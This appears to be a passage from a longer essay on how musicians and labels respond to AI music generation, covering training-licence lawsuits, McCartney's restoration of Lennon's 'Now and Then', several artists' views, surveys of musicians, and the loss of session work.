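In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Warner and Universal. The union claims that the labels licensed its members' performances for AI training without the musicians' consent and kept the settlement money, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on these claims.

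Legal permission to copy a recording comes from its copyright owner. A label that owns a recording can usually license it without asking anyone who played on it, unless a contract says otherwise. But a label may own fewer recordings than it thinks. In the Udio case, a judge ordered the labels to produce their agreements with artists for recordings they had registered as works made for hire, which the law treats as the company's own creations. Suno (2025) promptly told the Boston court about the order. A label that can't prove it owns a recording can't sue over it, and would have trouble selling permission to train on it.

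The labels' own complaint against Suno supports the union's moral case. In it, Universal and Sony say that Suno weakens artists' power to decide whether new uses of their work "align with their aesthetic and personal values". An artist who finds AI music distasteful is unlikely to mind it less because Universal was paid. If the decision belongs to artists, it's hard to see why a label should be able to make it for them.

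The Rolling Stones show how unevenly musicians control whether their recordings are used for training. Depending on old contracts, ABKCO could probably license the recording of "Satisfaction" for training without Jagger's consent. The band is generally reported to own its recordings from 1971 onward and license them to labels, so Jagger and Richards may well be able to refuse training on those. Sugar Blue, who played the memorable harmonica part on "Miss You" in 1978, almost certainly has no say in whether that recording is used.

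Asking every musician separately would be fairer to players like him, but it could make licensing nearly impossible. A single album may have thirty people on it. Some will have died, and one refusal could prevent the others' work from being licensed. Musicians already let unions negotiate rates for sessions and for the reuse of recordings in films. A similar agreement could guarantee players a share of AI money, even if it gave none of them a veto. That would answer the union's complaint about the settlements, but it wouldn't help a guitarist who doesn't want to be in the training data.

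Suno has promised that musicians can choose whether to take part in products built around them, and that they will be paid if they do. It plans to offer these products in what it calls the second phase of its partnerships, though the singer Ali Gatie already lets fans remix his songs on Suno. But Suno left the choice of music for training v6 to Warner, so an artist could turn down a product and still have their albums used to train the model.

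Musicians who own their recordings don't have this problem with labels, but they have less bargaining power. The country singer Anthony Justice and his company, 5th Wheel Records, sued Suno on behalf of independent artists. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that Suno's songs compete directly with the music it copied. Justice can agree or refuse without consulting anyone, but Suno has much less reason to ask him than to ask Warner, because it can easily do without one singer's albums.

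## Where other musicians draw the line

Paul McCartney has campaigned over AI training, which Jagger did not address, and has also released a song that depended on AI. Some other musicians, such as Alice Cooper and Grimes, are not mainly worried about being copied. Cooper thinks generated songs have no feeling in them, and Grimes invites people to copy her voice.

### McCartney and "Now and Then"

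John Lennon taped "Now and Then" at home in New York in the late 1970s, singing at the piano. His widow, Yoko Ono, later gave the tape to McCartney. The three surviving Beatles tried to finish the song in the 1990s but gave up. According to Harding (2023), in *What The Beatles can teach us about AI*, George Harrison vetoed the song and called it "rubbish".

The tape was part of the trouble. It had an electrical buzz, and nobody could turn the piano down without dulling Lennon's voice, because the two share many frequencies. For *Get Back*, a 2021 documentary about the Beatles, the director Peter Jackson used a custom AI system that could separate sounds recorded together. His system may have its own tricks, but a common method starts by slicing a recording into very short moments and measuring how loud each frequency is in each one. A model then estimates what share of each measurement belongs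 to the voice:

voice = recording × estimated share

If a measurement is 10 and the model estimates that 70% of it is the voice, the software keeps 7 and discards 3. Developers train such a model on songs that exist as separate parts. They mix the parts, have the model separate them, and compare the result with the originals.

Blabbermouth's *ALICE COOPER Says The Only Person Who Should Be Allowed To Use* (2023) quotes McCartney as saying the AI got Lennon's voice "pure", so that the band could then mix the record as usual. Unlike a voice clone, a system that only turns down parts of a tape can't add notes Lennon didn't sing. Many people missed the difference when McCartney first mentioned AI in June 2023. Harding describes a fan who demanded to know why Lennon was being turned into an AI model. Lennon's son Sean replied, "All we did was clean the noise from the vocal track." McCartney added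 that "nothing has been artificially or synthetically created", according to RTTNews' *Paul McCartney clarifies how AI is being used*. The song came out that November and later won a Grammy.

"Now and Then" easily meets Jagger's conditions, since Lennon wrote and sang it and the other Beatles played on it. Consent is a harder question, because neither Lennon nor Harrison, who died in 2001, could agree to the finished record. McCartney said there was "no question of copyright" because Ono had given him the tape. Harrison's widow, Olivia, said the faults in the tape had put him off and he would gladly have joined in, which may well be true but can't be confirmed.

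McCartney doesn't like what other people have done with his own voice. In The Paul McCartney Project's *Interview for Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* (2025), a transcript of a BBC interview from that January, he described an AI version of himself singing the Beach Boys' "God Only Knows", which he said he had never sung. He had been told that it didn't sound quite like him. He guessed that a perfect copy was five years away, but the person he was talking to said one year.

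McCartney brought this up while talking about copyright, but copyright wouldn't help him much. Brian Wilson and Tony Asher wrote "God Only Knows", so it is for the song's owners to complain about its use. McCartney's complaint is about his voice, and British law gives him no specific right to it. Stricter rules on AI training might help him indirectly, because whoever cloned his voice presumably used his recordings.

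The British government was then consulting on a plan to let AI companies train on material they found online unless its owners opted out. According to the BBC report *Paul McCartney*, critics objected that one songwriter can't notify thousands of companies or check what each has done. McCartney's argument was mostly about pay. He said music had paid the bills for him and his friends in Liverpool, and young people who couldn't earn from their songs would create less. "AI is great", he said, but it shouldn't "rip creative people off".

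In May 2025 he was among more than 400 British artists who signed an open letter asking the prime minister to let creators keep control over how AI companies use their work. According to MediaWrites' *Sound check*, the government changed course after this and other pressure, and in March 2026 it put off reforming copyright.

### Feeling and risk

On the radio in May 2026, the American rock singer Alice Cooper imagined inventing a good-looking rock star called Starboy, telling an AI system to make him sound like Tom Petty and Freddie Mercury, and having it write the album (Blabbermouth, *ALICE COOPER On A.I*, 2026). Cooper said the person who "just suggested what it should be" didn't write the songs, so he wondered who would get the money and whether somebody would have to write a cheque to the AI.

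Streaming money for a recording normally goes to whoever released it, even if that person only typed a prompt and owns no copyright in the result. Cooper's point about authorship is close to the U.S. Copyright Office's position on prompts. It is stricter than Jagger's request for input and thoughts.

Cooper's main objection is that AI has "never been in love" and "only knows words". He expects it to write a great song in every other respect, but says you can hear that the music doesn't come from any experience. That is doubtful, since hardly anyone passed Deezer's listening test. Singers also move people with songs about heartbreak that somebody else wrote, sometimes to order. A stronger objection would be that many listeners care where a song came from once they know. Cooper's objection is also much weaker if a person writes the words about their own life.

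In 2023 he joked that he would make a law allowing only McCartney to use AI, because everyone wants a new Beatles song. So he could apparently accept using AI to restore an old tape.

In June 2026 Madonna told Vogue Italia that "algorithms and artificial intelligence are the opposite of taking risks", and that this was "the opposite of making art". Paste's *Madonna speaks out against the use of AI* (2026) also quotes what she said just before that. She says she misses the days when painters, musicians and dancers worked in one place, and complains that a record deal now depends on how many followers you have. She may have been thinking about how labels choose artists at least as much as about music generators.

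The remark has some merit as a criticism of generators, because Keating and colleagues found that generated clips were similar to one another. But a person can still take a risk when using a generator, for instance by keeping a strange result that a sensible record label would reject.

The Australian songwriter Nick Cave is harsher. In *Nick Cave hits out at ‘demonic potential’ of AI song generators*, Reilly (2026) quotes him calling these products "indicators of this nascent technology's demonic potential". The headline of Euronews' *Our final, most soul-destroying humiliation* (2026) comes from the same warning. In 2023, when a fan sent him lyrics ChatGPT had written in his style, he called them "a grotesque mockery of what it is to be human". But in 2025 he said a video made with AI for his song "Tupelo" had softened his view somewhat. Like the Stones, he seems to accept AI more readily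 in a video than in a song.

### Grimes's offer

In 2023, the Canadian singer and producer Grimes launched Elf.Tech, a program that lets people release songs in her voice in exchange for half the recording royalties. Herrera (2026), in *Grimes says AI can make music*, reported that she sees this as a way to feel free at a time when people are cloning voices anyway. If the fisherman used her voice on his song about the boat and the recording earned $1,000 in royalties, she would get $500. He would presumably keep his songwriting income, since her share comes from the recording.

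Her offer doesn't contradict Jagger's refusal, because each was deciding about their own voice, but it does show that what he calls "obviously wrong" isn't obvious to every singer. She pointed out at the time that she had no record label to stop her, which probably helped. She also said she liked the idea of getting rid of copyright, so she may not mind training without consent either.

She is closer to Jagger on the songs. At a Fortune conference in June 2026, she insisted that humans must still play a central role and said the ability to write something truly new is rare. She urged artists to think of themselves as philosophers and poets.

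### Two people who use generators

Timbaland, who produced hits for Aaliyah, Missy Elliott and Justin Timberlake, has gone much further with AI than any of these musicians. In June 2025 he started a company around an AI-generated singer called TaTa, and he also advises Suno. Michigan Public's *Timbaland's AI music project is a ghost in a misguided machine* (2025) criticised the project. That June, a producer called K Fresh complained that Timbaland had put one of his beats into Suno without asking, and Timbaland apologised. So even someone this enthusiastic about generators accepted that he should have asked first.

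Telisha Jones, a Mississippi poet who had no music career to protect, writes lyrics, mostly from her own life, and uses Suno to turn them into R&B songs by an invented singer, Xania Monet. In 2025 the act got a record deal reportedly worth millions and reached a Billboard radio chart. Jones has described AI as a tool or an instrument. The R&B singer Kehlani complained that the person behind the act was doing none of the work. That isn't fair to Jones, who writes the lyrics, though she doesn't sing or play on the records.

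Jones probably satisfies Jagger, and she partly answers Cooper, because the experience in the lyrics is hers. The musicians line up roughly like this:

| Musician | AI as an aid | Releasing AI-generated songs | Copying a voice or style | Training without consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagger | Accepts it for dull tasks | Accepts it if the song is original and has the maker's input | Objects to both, more strongly to exact copies | Didn't mention it |
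| McCartney | Accepts it, and used it on Lennon's tape | No general rule, but AI mustn't "rip off" artists | Objects to fakes of his voice | Opposes it |
| Cooper | Jokingly allowed it for McCartney alone | Objects, because AI has no feelings and the prompter isn't the writer | Used it as an example without a separate objection | Didn't mention it |
| Madonna | Critical of AI in general | Critical of AI in general | Didn't mention it | Didn't mention it |
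| Cave | Softened on AI in videos | Condemns song generators | Hated a lyric in his style | No position in these remarks |
| Grimes | Accepts it | Accepts it, with humans in a central role | Offers her own voice for half the recording royalties | Unclear, but has favoured ending copyright |
| Timbaland | Accepts it | Does it | Apologised over another producer's beat | Works with Suno despite the lawsuits |
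| Jones | Accepts it | Does it, with her own lyrics | Uses an invented singer | Uses Suno despite the lawsuits |

### Surveys of musicians

Moises' *Tools, Not Tricks* (2026) reported a survey of 1,525 musicians conducted in November and December 2025. Moises sells AI tools for musicians and had the research firm Water & Music run the survey. About 80% of respondents came from Moises' users and followers, so the finding that 67% had used AI in the past year is weak evidence about musicians in general.

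Even in this AI-friendly group, most people used AI as an aid. Of the 1,021 respondents who had used it, 71% had split recordings into parts, much as Jackson's system did for Lennon's tape. Only 24%, or about one in six of everyone surveyed, had generated a full song from a prompt.

About 26% of respondents who earn money from music said AI had raised their income over the past year, while fewer than 4% said it had lowered it and 56% saw no change. This is weak evidence that AI does musicians little harm, because someone who had lost most of their session work might well have stopped paying for music software and so never seen the survey.

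About 20% of the AI users surveyed, or roughly 200 people, said AI had reduced what they spent on studio time or session musicians. Their savings appear to be someone else's lost income, but the survey didn't separate the two kinds of spending, so it's impossible to tell how many session musicians lost a fee.

Results from PRS for Music, which collects royalties for British songwriters, are much gloomier. MusicRadar's *It is clear why creators are concerned* reported that PRS commissioned the survey, which dates from September 2025. More than 2,630 members answered, according to *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music* (Moore, 2026). Of these, 79% worried about competition from AI-generated music, up five percentage points since 2023, and 76% agreed that AI could harm their livelihoods, according to PRS for Music's *More creators now worried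 about AI music competing with human created music*. Like Moises, PRS had a reason to want the results it got, because it is campaigning for stronger protection.

The two surveys don't really conflict, because Moises asked whether AI had changed people's income in the past year, while PRS asked whether it had the potential to. A songwriter who hasn't lost any income could still answer yes to the second question.

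### Imitation and replacement

People who clone Jagger's voice want Jagger in particular, but a producer who hires a session guitarist usually wants a good part, quickly, in whatever style suits the song. An AI music generator can now supply something like that without copying any one guitarist. Musicians have lost work without being imitated before. When films got recorded sound in the late 1920s, cinemas dismissed thousands of musicians who had accompanied silent films.

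Suppose the fisherman has always paid a neighbour $100 to play the fiddle on his songs. For the song about the boat, he writes the words and tune himself and has a generator add the fiddle. He has followed Jagger's rule, because he copied nobody and put plenty of himself into the song, but his neighbour is $100 worse off. If he could never have afforded a fiddler, nobody loses any money.

It's hard to say which case is more common. Berklee's *In Sync*, a 2026 Adobe-supported survey of 1,003 people, found that 32.7% had used AI-generated music as the final soundtrack of something they published. Some would otherwise have paid for music, and others would have used their own or none.

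A famous name gives some protection against this kind of loss. Robert Kyncl, who runs Warner Music and appeared with Grimes at the Fortune conference, predicted that a glut of poor AI music would send audiences looking for human-only services. That might help musicians whom people choose by name. It would do much less for those who play on advertisements, because hardly anyone looks up who they are.

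Fame seems to affect which harm musicians notice more than it affects whether they accept AI. Jagger and McCartney both talked about hearing copies of themselves, as might be expected of stars with famous voices. But Cooper and Madonna are also famous and made different complaints, while Grimes welcomed the copies. Richards came closer to objecting to generic songs when he asked for new input, though he was talking about what he wants to hear, not about anyone's job.

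Being unknown doesn't determine a musician's view of AI either. An AI generator gave Jones a career, but when the music software company Muse Group surveyed its users, those aged 18 to 24 were the most opposed to AI features, at 28%. Many of them presumably still have careers to build, though age is a poor measure of fame and they may have had other reasons for their opposition.

Money probably matters as well. The Stones could easily afford extra players for *Foreign Tongues* instead of using a generator, but someone in Jones's position might not have been able to hire a band. Magazines also interview stars far more often than session players, which may be why the public hears more about fake voices than about lost bookings.

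The remedies that stars and labels are fighting for wouldn't do much to stop AI from replacing musicians. A right in one's voice doesn't help a guitarist, and the Isbell suit concerns musicians well known enough that users would type their names into Suno. Even if McCartney got everything he wanted on training, companies could still pay for recordings and build a generator that takes session work. The musicians' union wants players to get a share of the labels' AI money, which would pay them for old sessions but wouldn't bring them new ones.

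Unions have sometimes dealt with replacement directly. In 2003 Broadway musicians struck for four days when producers wanted to abolish minimum orchestra sizes and prepared computerised "virtual orchestras" to play instead. The musicians kept the minimums, though at lower numbers. They didn't have to prove that a machine had copied a particular violinist. But an agreement like that needs an employer to sign it, and it wouldn't get the fisherman's neighbour her $100.
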